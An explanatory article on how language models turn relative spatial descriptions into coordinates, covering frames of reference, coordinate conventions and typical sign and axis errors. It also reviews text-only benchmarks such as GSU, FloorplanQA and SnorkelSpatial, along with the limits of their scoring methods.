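# How language models turn relative positions into coordinates, and why their answers can contradict their own calculations

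## How a relative description becomes a coordinate

A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. People now give these models many jobs that involve space, such as steering a robot, furnishing a room, placing blocks in a game, or clicking a button on a screen. Instructions for these jobs tend to contain relative descriptions, which locate a thing relative to another thing or a viewer ("two steps left of the lamp"). The software that carries out the job needs numbers, so the model has to turn the words into a coordinate.

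The geometry is simple, and the best recent models can do it. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed every test route on a text-only grid correctly, though most other models tested had trouble when directions depended on which way the traveller was facing. But a short phrase leaves a lot unspecified, and a model that fills one gap wrongly still produces a well-formed coordinate for the wrong place.

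### The six steps

The conversion goes like this:

1. Find the reference point, the object or viewer from which the description measures.
2. Choose the frame of reference, which settles what fixes the directions: the viewer's body, the grid or compass, or an object's own front.
3. Assign each direction word to an axis. For someone facing east on an ordinary map, "in front" runs along x and "left" runs along y.
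4. Assign its sign, so that "left" either adds to y or subtracts from it.
5. Add the offset, which is the signed amount for each axis, to the reference point.
6. Write the result in the required coordinate convention: the rules for where the origin lies, which way each axis grows, what order the numbers come in and what scale they use.

Psychologists have divided the human version of the task into similar steps. *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* (Lins and Schöner, 2019) summarises an analysis by Logan and Sadler of how a person connects a phrase like "the blue item to the left of the red one" with a scene. The person locates the two objects, then sets the origin, orientation, direction and scale of a reference frame, then places a template over the reference object that rates how well each surrounding place fits the word "left", and finally checks the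 candidate against the template. In their own experiment, Lins and Schöner had people move a cursor to the item among twelve that such a phrase described. The cursor paths bent towards wrong items of the right colour. They bent further than the separate effects would predict when a pair of items had the right colours in the reverse arrangement, so people are also somewhat drawn to the mirror-image answer.

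In the template a person uses to interpret a relative description, an object can be more or less to the left, and the listener only has to pick the best candidate in view. A coordinate is exact, so the model needs a distance along every axis and has to supply any that the description leaves out.

The reference point can also be ambiguous. A player in the game Minecraft is two blocks tall, and MakeCode for Minecraft's *Why Learn Coordinates?* explains that the player's position is that of the feet, with the head one block higher. "Two blocks above the player" is therefore a different block depending on whether the model counts from the feet or the head.

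The list divides the task into six stages, but a model may not work through those stages internally. *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models* (van Noesel, 2026) includes the same caution about a similar division between finding a path and putting it into directions.

### Frames of reference

*Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting spatial commands, draws on the linguist Levinson's three frames of reference. An egocentric frame (Levinson's "relative") takes its directions from the viewer's body, a fixed frame ("absolute") takes them from the grid or the compass, and an intrinsic frame takes them from the reference object's own front, back and sides. An egocentric description therefore involves a located object, a reference object and a viewpoint, while an intrinsic one needs no viewpoint. *The role of scene type and priming in the processing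 and selection* adds that "in front of" and "behind" are ambiguous until the listener knows which frame the speaker has in mind.

A viewer at (0, 0) looks north at a car at (0, 10) whose bonnet points east, and someone says that a ball lies 2 m in front of the car. This description is ambiguous, because the ball is at (2, 10) if "in front of" refers to the car's own front, but at (0, 8) if it means the side nearer the viewer. Sidhu and Hockenmaier report that many models described an object between the viewer and the reference object as "behind" the reference object, as if the reference object were itself the viewer. A model that interpreted the ball's position in the same way would put it at (0, 12).

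Movement brings in a further choice, because a fixed frame stays put and an egocentric one turns with the traveller. Sidhu and Hockenmaier use the instruction "right 2, forward 1", starting from (0, 0) with the traveller facing up the grid. In the fixed version, "right" always adds to x and "forward" always adds to y, so the traveller ends at (2, 1). In the egocentric version the traveller turns right, walks two steps to (2, 0), and is now facing along x. "Forward" continues that way, to (3, 0). (A traveller who sidestepped without turning would end at (2, 1) again, so "go right" needs its own definition.)

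Changing viewpoint seems to be the hard part for many models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao et al., 2026) tested thirteen models on written descriptions of household scenes and found that performance dropped sharply on questions that required a change of viewpoint.

### The formula, and a chair

On axes where x grows to the east and y grows to the north, one formula covers everything between choosing the frame and writing the result:

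position = r + f(cos θ, sin θ) + l(−sin θ, cos θ)

Here r is the reference point, θ is the heading (the direction the viewer faces, measured anticlockwise from east), f is the distance forward and l is the distance to the left. Distances backward or to the right are negative. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) is an arrow one unit long that points where the viewer is facing. Rotating it a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (−sin θ, cos θ), which points to the viewer's left. *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, Open Robotics' reference document for the robot software ROS, prescribes the same arrangement, with x forward and y left for a robot's body, and X east and Y north for the ground.

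Now take a person at (4, 7) who faces east. A chair is 2 m in front of the person and 3 m to the left. East means θ = 0, so cos θ is 1 and sin θ is 0, and the formula gives

(4, 7) + 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) = (6, 10).

Each direction word changes only one coordinate when the person faces along an axis, but changes both at any other angle. If the person turned to face 30° north of east, for example, the chair would be at about (4.2, 10.6).

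The useful thing about the chair is that different mistakes send it to different places.

| What the model does | Where it puts the chair | Distance from the true position |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | (6, 10) | 0 |
| Subtracts for "left" instead of adding (sign error) | (6, 4) | 6 m |
| Ignores the heading and assumes north (frame error) | (1, 9) | 5.1 m |
| Reads the directions from someone facing the person (frame error) | (2, 4) | 7.2 m |
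| Puts each offset on the other axis (axis swap) | (7, 9) | 1.4 m |
| Swaps the two final coordinates (axis swap) | (10, 6) | 5.7 m |

A sign error always puts the object twice the offset from its correct position, here 6 m for an offset of 3 m. Otherwise, the size of the miss is a poor guide to which error the model made. If it puts the offsets on the wrong axes, the chair lands only 1.4 m from its correct position. That would count as a near miss in a distance-based score, even though the model has mixed up forward and sideways.

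Checking how far the chair is from the person doesn't help much either. The true distance is √13, about 3.6 m, and every wrong answer in the table gives the same distance except the swap of the final coordinates, because the other mistakes rotate or reflect the offset without changing its length.

Some test questions also hide errors. If the person had been facing north, a model that ignored the heading would still have answered correctly. Swapping the final coordinates would not have changed the answer if the chair had been at (8, 8). To separate these errors, a question must use a heading other than the default and have two different final coordinates.

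Even then, one answer can have several explanations. Open Robotics warns that a traditional compass bearing is zero at north and increases clockwise. East is therefore a bearing of 90°. If the model uses that 90° as θ in the formula, it places the chair as if the person faced north, at (1, 9). It would place the chair at the same point if it ignored the heading altogether.

### Conventions

The answer (6, 4) is a more common example of the same problem. It is a sign error on the axes above but correct on a computer screen, where y usually increases downward.

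W3C's *CSSOM View Module Level 1*, a specification for web browsers, places the origin of the screen at the top left corner, with x growing rightwards and y growing downwards. A figure on the screen who faces the right-hand edge has the top of the screen on the left. Three units to the left therefore means subtracting 3 from y, and the chair is at (6, 4). To keep the heading anticlockwise as the eye sees it, the formula needs a change of sign in every y term:

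position = r + f(cos θ, −sin θ) + l(−sin θ, −cos θ)

A programmer who copies the original version onto a screen gets (6, 10), which is on the figure's right. The University of Amsterdam's course notes *Image Representation* give the general rule behind this result, which is that the same rotation matrix turns an arrow anticlockwise when y points up and clockwise when y points down.

A grader who sees only (6, 4) cannot tell whether the model reversed "left" or used screen coordinates, where y grows downward. If the question never stated a convention, the answer may not be an error. A second question, with the person facing north and the chair 2 m straight ahead, can distinguish these explanations. A model that uses screen coordinates will answer (4, 5), while one that only reverses left and right will still answer (4, 9).

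Other fields use other coordinate conventions. In image processing, scikit-image's *A crash course on NumPy for images* gives the row first and then the column, counting from the top left, and warns that this differs from (x, y). *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, Daly and colleagues, 2016), which defines a widely used map format, puts longitude before latitude. It also explains how to convert a point to a "geo" URI, which writes a location as a link and puts latitude first. In Minecraft, X increases to the east, Y increases with height, and Z increases to the south.

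The table gives the chair's position in each of these systems. The person always faces east (or the right-hand edge) and stands 4 units along the east-west or left-right axis and 7 along the other. The offsets are 2 and 3 in each system's units.

| Convention | Origin | Order of the numbers, and which way each grows | Person | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical plot | Bottom left | x right, y up | (4, 7) | (6, 10) |
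| Screen pixels | Top left | x right, y down | (4, 7) | (6, 4) |
| Matrix or image array | Top left | row down, column right | (7, 4) | (4, 6) |
| Minecraft | A fixed point in the world | X east, Y up, Z south | (4, 65, 7) | (6, 65, 4) |
| GeoJSON | Equator and Greenwich meridian | longitude east, latitude north | (4, 7) | (6, 10) |
| "geo" URI | Equator and Greenwich meridian | latitude north, longitude east | (7, 4) | (10, 6) |

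The swapped answer, (10, 6), is correct for a "geo" URI and in the north-east-down scheme that some outdoor robots use. The answer that ignores the heading, (1, 9), would be correct if the speaker used "forward" and "left" as fixed names for up and left on the grid.

In Minecraft, the second coordinate is height. A model that treats it as the second number on a flat plot adds 3 to the height and puts the chair in the air at (6, 68, 7). The game also has a notation for relative positions, with a tilde before each number. According to MakeCode for Minecraft, (~5, ~0, ~0) is always five blocks east of the player, whichever way the player is looking. The numbers are offsets from the player's position along fixed axes, so a model still has to work out that "left" means north to write the chair's position as (~2, ~0, ~-3).

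A range check detects swapped latitude and longitude only for some places. Mount Everest is at about 27° north and 86° east, which GeoJSON writes as [86, 27], with longitude first. Swapping the numbers gives a position in the Arctic Ocean at 86° north, which passes the check because 86 is a valid latitude. The same mistake for a place at longitude 139 would be detected, because latitude can't exceed 90. Coordinates also have to be in the scale the tool expects, so a position that is correct in pixels is wrong for a tool that uses a scale from 0 to 1000.

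Human engineers make these mistakes too. Open Robotics says the reason for having a standard is that inconsistent conventions cause integration problems and software bugs.

### How errors build up along a route

A route of ten moves needs ten conversions, each starting from the position and heading that the previous one produced. If a model gets each conversion right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For twenty conversions, it is about 36%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, the model would need to be right about 99% of the time on each. Errors also accumulate within a single conversion. If it has six steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, the coordinate will be correct about 74% of the time.

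Real errors are probably not independent. If a model picks its convention once, at the start, and picks correctly 95% of the time, all ten steps may be right or wrong together. In that case, the whole route succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as each step.

A mistake about heading also affects later steps more than a mistake in arithmetic does. Suppose a route starts at (0, 0) facing north, and the instructions are to walk 3, turn right, walk 4, turn left and walk 2. The correct end point is (4, 5). A model that counts 5 steps instead of 4 after the first turn ends at (5, 5), and the error stays at one unit however long the route continues. A model that turns left instead of right at the first corner walks to (−4, 3). When it then turns left as instructed, it faces south instead of north, so it walks the last 2 steps in the wrong direction and ends at (−4, 1), even though it followed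 the last two instructions correctly.

Occasionally a model makes an error but still gets the right final position. For example, a model that reverses left and right at every turn traces the mirror image of the route, which still ends at the starting point if the route is a closed loop.

The scoring method affects how accurate a model appears. Van Noesel measured the share of a maze path that a model got right before its first error. For a ten-step route at 95% accuracy per step, with independent errors, that share averages about 76%, although only 60% of the routes are entirely correct. At twenty steps, the average share falls to 61% with the same accuracy per step. Van Noesel acknowledges that the score can seem to decay in larger mazes even if the number of correct steps before the first error stays the same.

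The thesis also illustrates how heading adds to the work. Van Noesel asked two Gemini models to give their solutions as coordinates, as directions on the page, or as moves from the walker's point of view. When the maze description already used coordinates, a path in coordinates needed no conversion. Directions on the page require comparing neighbouring cells. Moves from the walker's point of view also require keeping track of the heading, and both models did worst on these. For example, the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), given as rows and columns, runs down, then right on the page. For a walker who starts out facing south, as in van Noesel's mazes, the same path is forward, then left.

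### Wrong calculations and answer contradictions

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use these steps to keep track of the current heading and position, and a reader can inspect them. On the viewpoint questions that Pan and colleagues set, asking for a chain of thought raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 32 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B by 16.

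When a model writes out its working, readers can distinguish two kinds of failure. In a wrong calculation, the working reaches a wrong result and the answer repeats it. In an answer contradiction, the final answer or action disagrees with what the model's own working concluded. Contradictions are possible because a model generates its answer the same way it generates the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. The working usually has a strong influence on that prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will match.

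In the chair example, with y pointing up, the correct answer is (6, 10). If the model treats "left" as a subtraction, calculates (6, 4) and answers (6, 4), it has made a wrong calculation. If it calculates (6, 10) but answers (6, 4), the error is an answer contradiction. A grader who reads only the answers will record both cases as the same mistake. The grader will also mark the model correct if it calculates (6, 4) but answers (6, 10).

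Models also make mistakes within their working that are easy to confuse with answer contradictions. Sidhu and Hockenmaier give several examples. A model facing down the grid correctly stated that smaller x values were to its right, then concluded in the same sentence that they were to its left. GPT-4o, facing −X, correctly described a right turn as 90 degrees clockwise, which leads to +Y, but then gave its new heading as +X, which is where "right" points on a fixed grid. Some larger models worked out a new heading after a turn and then did not use it in the next step. In each case the model contradicts something it wrote earlier, but if the final answer follows from the last result in the working, the failure is a wrong calculation. An answer contradiction occurs only when the answer conflicts with the working's conclusion, not just with a correct line earlier in the working.

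Comparing the working with the answer also requires knowing the coordinate convention. If the task asked for latitude first, an answer of (10, 6) doesn't contradict working that concludes (6, 10). The model has done the last of the six steps, putting the coordinates in the requested order, without writing it down.

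## Tests in text alone: directions, routes and floor plans

If a model shown a photograph of a kitchen puts the kettle on the wrong side of the sink, it may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and then mixed up left and right. A written description rules out the first explanation, so Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, left images out of their test. They also worried that researchers would credit a model with understanding the layout when it had scored well by picking up visual cues.

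Text-only tests also allow shortcuts. The words "bed" and "wall" often occur together, so a model can guess that a bed stands against a wall without working out the room's layout. Jiang and colleagues found that models relied on familiar arrangements in this way, and named one recurring case the "bed-north hallucination". Coloured blocks on a bare grid give a model less to guess from, since nothing about a red block makes (3, 4) more likely than (4, 3). But a grid is far simpler than a real room.

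Each problem in StepGame, a test from 2022, is a list of sentences saying that one item is to the left of, above or below another, with no pictures or coordinates. The model has to give the relation between two items that no single sentence connects. If A is left of B, and B is directly above C, then A is above and to the left of C. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Li found that models were good at turning each sentence into a relation but struggled to chain several together. StepGame's answers are direction words, so it doesn't test whether a model would get the signs, order or scale of a coordinate right. According to Pan and colleagues, SiT-Bench and other later text tests added more realistic scenes and changes over time.

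### Routes and blocks on a grid

Sidhu and Hockenmaier's Grid Spatial Understanding (GSU), published in March 2026, uses coordinates in its tasks and has 100 test items for each. In the follower task, the model reads a list of moves and gives the coordinates of the end point. In the instructor task, it reads the coordinates along a route and writes the moves. The traveller starts at the origin facing up the grid and makes one to four moves of 1 to 10 units each. In the egocentric version, each move left, right or back also turns the traveller.

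One route in the instructor task runs from (0, 0) to (0, 7), then to (0, −1), then to (−4, −1). The correct answer is "forward 7, backward 8, right 4". The last move is "right" because the traveller faces down the grid after the second move, so smaller x values are on the traveller's right. With fixed directions, the last move would be "left 4".

A variant of the instructor task has no coordinates. The model starts out facing north and rewrites compass moves as turns, so that "West 3, East 8, South 1, South 10" becomes "left 3, backward 8, right 1, forward 10". GPT-4o got this example right.

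The model also does two location tasks, in which it reads the coordinates of several blocks and says in words where one of them is, relative either to a viewer with a stated heading or to another block as the viewer sees it. Sidhu and Hockenmaier score each answer by dividing the number of direction words it shares with the correct answer by the number of different direction words in the two answers combined, then multiplying by 100. If the correct answer is "front, left", then "front" scores 50 and "front, above" scores 33.

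The prompts for all these tasks included one worked example with its reasoning written out. The first four columns of scores below give the percentage of answers that were entirely correct, and the last two give the average overlap out of 100.

| Model | Follow a 2D route, turning | Describe a route, fixed directions | Describe a route, turning | Compass moves into turns | Locate relative to viewer | Locate relative to another block |
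|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 69 | 6 | 9 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49 | 100 | 47 | 53 | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 89 | 67 | 93 | 96.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after extra training | 82 | 57 | 61 | 99 | 87.2 | 81.8 |

With 100 items, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small gaps in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between fixed and turning directions is much larger. Qwen2.5-72B described every route correctly when the directions were fixed, and fewer than half when they turned with the traveller. It did only slightly better when given compass moves instead of coordinates, so most of its errors came from turning. GPT-4o improved from 67% to 93% without coordinates, which suggests that it could usually work out a turn but made more mistakes when it also had to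 read positions off a grid.

GPT-4o did worse on longer routes in the follower task. It got all 25 one-move routes right, then 18 of 25 with two moves (72%), 17 with three (68%) and 11 with four (44%). A model that made each move after the first correctly 80% of the time would score 80%, 64% and 51% on the longer routes, which is not far from these results with only 25 routes of each length.

GPT-4o's perfect score on one-move routes doesn't show that it can handle turns, because the traveller starts out facing up the grid, which is the default heading. A two-move route that begins with "forward" doesn't test turns either. A model that ignored turns would get every one-move route right, perhaps a quarter of the two-move routes, and very few of the rest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 92%, 20%, 4% and 0% as the routes got longer, so it may have no ability to track a heading, despite its overall score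 of 29%.

GPT-4o did better on three-dimensional routes, scoring 84%. Moves up and down don't turn the traveller, so these routes have fewer turns to track.

Scores on the location tasks also depended on which way the viewer faced. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77 out of 100 when the viewer faced up the grid and 38 when the viewer faced down it. Mistral-7B's scores varied less, between 29 and 37, but were low in every direction.

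#### The errors in the written working

Few of the errors were in basic arithmetic. Besides working out headings and then not using them, as described earlier, models abandoned correct moves they had already worked out. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was at x = −3, facing the negative x direction, and had to move 8 steps back. It correctly wrote that this meant increasing x by 8, but then wrote that it should decrease x by 8 because it was facing negative x, and arrived at −11 instead of 5. In an opposite case, a model facing negative x wrongly placed positive x on its right but still made the correct turn.

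When a block lay in only one direction from the viewer, weaker models often added a second direction. For instance, they described a block directly to the right as to the front right. When locating one block relative to another, models more often omitted a direction, but when they added one, it was most likely to be left or right. Qwen2.5-72B wrote "left" for "right" more often than the reverse.

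Reversing front and back was the main error for many models in that last task. In one of Sidhu and Hockenmaier's examples, the viewer is at the origin, facing the positive y direction. A red block is at (0, 8, −7) and a blue block is at (0, 7, −8), so the blue block is lower and nearer to the viewer. The correct description is "below and in front of" the red block, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote "below and to the back of". As with the car in the previous section, some of these answers would be correct under another reading of "in front of". But the models had been given instructions and examples, and Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that the models tended not to follow them on this point.

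#### Extra training

Sidhu and Hockenmaier also trained small models on 3,000 examples of each task. Llama-3.1-8B at first got worse at navigation. They then added written working to the training examples, and its score on 2D routes rose from 33% to 82%, above GPT-4o's, but its score for describing routes with fixed directions fell from 69% to 57%.

Flan-T5, a model with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached 95% on describing routes with turns. Its score on following routes is less certain, because the paper gives both 80% and 30% for the same 2D task. Both times it reports an average error of 4.21 units, which fits the lower score better, because at 80% the wrong answers would have to be about 21 units off on average. The training and test items came from the same generator, so these scores don't show that the models can handle turns in other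 kinds of text.

### Fixed directions and changes of viewpoint

Jiang and colleagues found the same divide in descriptions of rooms. People described 100 photographs of indoor scenes, and a program generated another 80 scenes with exact geometry. Models did well when the text used compass directions and badly when it used left and right or clock-face positions ("at 3 o'clock"). Half of the generated scenes leave out some facts, so the correct answer to some questions is that it can't be determined.

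Compass directions may not be the best choice of fixed frame, though. Ithivatana and Bennett (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, placed an agent in a warehouse laid out as a grid and used a simulation to compute the correct answers. GPT-5-mini followed a series of moves and then gave the agent's compass direction from a target object, with 100 problems in each experiment. It was highly accurate on short and moderately long series but less accurate on long ones. It did better when the problems referred to coloured walls instead of north, south, east and west. Coloured walls and compass directions are both fixed, so having a fixed frame can't explain the advantage. Perhaps a named wall gives the model something definite to check its position against, while "north" also leads it to treat up the page as forward.

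In the household scenes of Pan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of simple facts right in English but only about 23% of questions that required a change of viewpoint. People also struggle with these questions when they have only text. Native speakers who took a pilot version of the test in eight languages scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in every language, and about 41% on questions about objects that had moved. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of holding a whole room in memory from a description. The zeros might also mean that the marking was very strict. Either way, a model's low score on the viewpoint questions doesn't show that it lacks an ability that people have.

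### The right direction and the wrong rule

The tests so far mostly show that a model went wrong somewhere between the description and the answer, but not where. In *Conversational Orientation Reasoning*, Huang (2025) had a model write out each stage separately, so the mistake can be located.

The task reverses the chair problem by making the heading the unknown. A person near Gongguan station in Taipei says, in Traditional Chinese, "I am at Exit 2, and restaurant 5 is on my right." The exit is at (5, 4) and the restaurant at (6, 4). Subtracting gives (1, 0), so the restaurant is to the east. East is on the right of someone facing north, so the person faces north.

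Huang trained Taiwan-LLM-13B on the stages one at a time: finding the landmark and its relation to the speaker, turning the coordinates into a compass direction, and applying the rule that connects the direction to the speaker's heading. The trained model solved all 696 test problems from clean text, and 98.1% when the text came from speech recognition software, which introduced errors.

In 9 of its 13 mistakes, the model found the right landmarks and compass directions but misapplied the rule at the final stage. The rule has only 16 cases, one for each combination of four directions and four relations. On a map of the Taipei Main Station area, which the model had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 94.6%, and 22 of its 29 mistakes also came at the final stage.

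In one example, a person at (4, 4) has a restaurant at (4, 5) in front and a station exit at (3, 4) on the left. The model correctly worked out that the restaurant was to the north and the exit to the west. Either fact is enough to conclude that the person faces north. But in the next step the model wrote that the restaurant was "on my left", although two steps earlier it had placed it in front. It then wrote that north and west are both on the left of someone facing south, and answered "south". This is a calculation error rather than an answer contradiction, but checking the coordinates alone would not reveal it.

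The rule for left and right was the weakest stage, even though the setting was easy in some ways. Every landmark lay directly north, south, east or west of the speaker, and a program had synthesised the speech.

### Floor plans

Questions about floor plans can include exact positions. *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 questions, 8 about each of 2,000 room layouts. The layouts are written in JSON, a text format, and list each piece of furniture with the coordinates of its corners. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of them, split equally among kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms, and the other 200 came from three-dimensional scenes designed by people. Gemini's layouts used screen coordinates, in which y increases downward, so the researchers converted them to a system in which y increases upward.

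Only some of the questions involve a relative direction. In the clearest example, the model has to calculate how far an object can slide left, right, up or down before it touches something. The others test the geometry a model needs once it has the coordinates: the distance between two objects, the angle from one to another, whether a new desk would fit, or the shortest route past the furniture. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the correct value, or 5% for the area of free floor.

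GPT-5 got 99.8% of the distance questions right in kitchens but only 69% in the human-designed rooms. Furniture in the generated rooms is always a rectangle lined up with the axes, so its centre is the average of its corners. In the human-designed rooms it can have any shape and orientation. The x-coordinate of the centre of such a shape is

C<sub>x</sub> = (1 / 6A) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> + x<sub>i+1</sub>)(x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i+1</sub> − x<sub>i+1</sub>y<sub>i</sub>),

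where A, the signed area, is half the sum of the terms in the second bracket, and the sum runs around all the corners. Almost all the wrong distances came from mistakes in this calculation. The models then usually computed the distance between their two wrong centres correctly.

GPT-5 scored 83% on the object-sliding task in kitchens and 49.5% in the human-designed rooms. Models often replaced a slanted object with an upright rectangle around it, which changes the size of the gap.

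The names of objects also affected the answers. Rodionov and colleagues swapped the labels on the furniture, so that a bed might be called a "chair", and left every coordinate unchanged. A model that used only the coordinates should score the same. On sliding questions, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 60.5% to 40% and that of gpt-oss-20B from 40% to 28%, while Qwen3-235B barely changed. Choosing different objects for the same questions moved scores by as much as 10 points, so only the drop for gpt-oss-120B is clearly more than chance. Scores on questions about angles changed much less for both gpt-oss models.

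Letting GPT-4.1 run Python code raised its score in the human-designed rooms from 56% to 99% on distances and from 47% to 83.5% on sliding, but halved its score on shortest routes, from 25% to 12.5%. In the generated rooms, its score on sliding fell from 56.5% to 48%. Code could do the arithmetic, but GPT-4.1 still had to choose the right method. In one case, a dishwasher could move 1.96 m, but the model's program counted its contact with a neighbouring object as a collision and returned zero.

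### What the scoring hides

The easiest FloorplanQA questions can't reveal many of the errors described in the previous section. As in the chair example, a distance doesn't change when a model reverses a sign or swaps the axes throughout. The angle questions ask for the unsigned angle from north, which is 40° whether an object lies 40° to the left or right of north. High scores on these questions show good arithmetic, but a model could get them even if it reversed left and right.

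For angles, the 2% tolerance allows an error of 3° when the correct answer is 150° but only 0.2° when it is 10°.

Exact match, which GSU uses for routes, catches every sign error that changes the end point, but it gives zero both to a model that gets one move in four wrong and to one that gets every move wrong. Average distance from the correct point distinguishes these cases, and in GSU it mostly ranked models as exact match did. However, answers without coordinates must be assigned some distance. Two small models that got nothing right before training both have an average miss of exactly 34.64 units on 2D routes, which looks like a fixed penalty. Qwen2.5-7B's average miss was 22.5 units, although the average route was only about 13 units long, so many of its answers were probably unreadable. It scored 56% on these routes without the worked example and 9% with it, so the example may have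 disrupted the format of its answers more than its ability to work out positions.

With word overlap, the penalty for reversing a direction depends on how many other directions the answer contains. Writing "right" for "left" scores 0 if that is the only direction, 33 if there is one other correct direction, and 50 if there are two. Leaving out a direction also loses fewer points than getting it wrong. If the correct answer is "front, left", then "front" scores 50 and "front, right" scores 33. A model that leaves out directions it is unsure of can therefore outscore one that guesses.

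The model that scores highest can depend on whether answers are marked strictly or given partial credit. Pan and colleagues asked models to write out a whole scene as a network of objects and containers, and the two marking methods produced substantially different rankings.

Guessing can raise scores on questions with few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions about rotation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English but between 0 and 3% in most of the other languages Pan and colleagues tried. A model that understood rotation would be unlikely to do so much worse in another language. Rodionov and colleagues guarded against a bias towards one answer by making "yes" correct for half of their questions about whether an object fits, but random guessing would still score about 50%.

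Answers in the wrong format can make a model score below chance. Huang also trained the Taiwanese model to give only the heading, without any working, and it got 12.8% right, when guessing among four directions would give 25%. Half of its outputs broke the required format, and about 26% of the rest were correct, so the model was guessing. Huang's separate measure of the quality of the intermediate steps evidently missed the most common error, a misapplied direction rule. The measure gave a perfect 1.000 on the Taipei Main Station map, where 22 answers contained that error.

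A limit on answer length can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit on 51% of FloorplanQA questions and got 39% of all questions right, compared with 65% for GPT-5. On the questions each model finished, Gemini got about 79% right and GPT-5 about 68%. Gemini reached the limit most often on the hardest questions, so 79% overstates its accuracy, but the 39% score is mostly due to the limit.

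### Newer models and harder problems

The best models can now follow long sequences of turns. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* has 330 problems in which pieces move and rotate on a square board, with 10 to 200 actions per problem. The board can also rotate and turn the pieces with it, so a piece facing south faces north after the board makes a half turn. Unlike in GSU, moving left doesn't change a piece's heading, so a model can't apply one test's rules to the other.

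GPT-5.4 solved 99% of these problems. The earlier GPT-5 solved 74%, and gpt-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, solved only 15%. About 20 of the 33 models scored between 11 and 16%, which is probably what a model would get by guessing. These models include two reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extended reasoning was not always enough. Snorkel AI gave each model up to ten attempts to produce an answer in the required format, so most formatting failures did not affect the scores. It has since archived the test.

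Gemini 3 Pro also solved harder GSU routes that Sidhu and Hockenmaier tried, with arbitrary numbers of moves, fractional distances and turns that didn't line up with the axes. It did worse when it had to combine the tasks by following a route, picking out two structures from a long list of single blocks, and describing where one was relative to the other from its final viewpoint. Its average overlap was 62 out of 100. It sometimes mixed up similar shapes, and it still had trouble with front and back.

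Some of that loss may come from ambiguity in the question. In one example, a row of blocks runs from x = −3 to x = 3 and a flat frame from x = 0 to x = 5. Gemini compared their centres and called the row "left" of the frame, which matched the expected answer. But the two overlap, so an answer that didn't mention "left" might also be reasonable.

Planning moves is harder than following instructions. In Ithivatana and Bennett's tests, GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped much more sharply when it had to find the shortest series of moves than when it had to follow long instructions. They also gave a smaller set of planning problems to ChatGPT-5.2 with extended thinking, Gemini-Pro-3.1 and Grok-Expert, and even these models had difficulty pushing pallets into place in a required order. A planner has to consider positions it may never reach, and one bad push can block the next.

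Writing out intermediate steps seems to help most when a model has to track many positions. In *SpatialBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the small mazes without a chain of thought and 78% with one. How the maze is written can also make a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a chain of thought in both cases, solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes given as a sequence of symbols but only 34% of those drawn as a grid of characters.

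More reasoning made little difference in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a test of 80 questions about three-dimensional scenes. In earlier runs, turning up the reasoning did not change the scores of two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 lost 2 points each, or one or two questions. Many of the questions are short and depend on a convention, such as which way is left, and a model that starts with the wrong one can reason at length and still give the wrong answer.

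The latest run tested 16 models, including the newest in any of these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since come out. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 75 of the 80 questions correctly. All five of its errors were among the 12 questions on linear algebra and vectors, where no model got more than 7 right. All 16 models failed the same two of these questions. One asked for the direction of a sidestep to the left, and the other asked for the angle to a target, where a positive angle meant the target was on the left.

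Programmers usually find a sideways direction with a cross product, which takes two arrows and returns a third at right angles to both. The order of the two arrows determines which way the third points. In a right-handed coordinate system, up × forward points left, and forward × up points right. A left-handed system, which some game engines use, reverses both. Snap found that most of the models got the order wrong, a sign error that gave them right instead of left.

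The uniform failure still overstates the problem, because a model could correctly point left and still fail. Models had to write their solutions as a sequence of named operations, and the scorer rejected any solution that left out a required one. Models most often left out the operation that rescales an arrow to length one, which doesn't change where the arrow points. Other solutions failed because they lacked the final line marked as the answer.

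## Tests of whether a model's answers agree with one another

Most of the tests so far compare each answer with an answer key. Researchers can also ask a model many questions about the same layout and check whether any single map could make all the answers true. This requires no answer key, so it works even for a layout that nobody has measured.

Suppose a model answers that the lamp is west of the chair, the chair is west of the door, and the door is west of the lamp. Each answer is plausible on its own, but together they require x<sub>lamp</sub> < x<sub>chair</sub> < x<sub>door</sub> < x<sub>lamp</sub>, which is impossible. If each answer is drawn as an arrow from the western object to the eastern one, the three arrows form a cycle.

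The inconsistency score is the share of relations that must be reversed to remove all the cycles. Here one reversal out of three is enough, so the score is 33%. The score doesn't show which answers are wrong, because reversing any of the three would remove the cycle. It can also undercount the errors. If the true order from west to east is door, chair, lamp, then the first two answers are wrong, but the score counts only one error.

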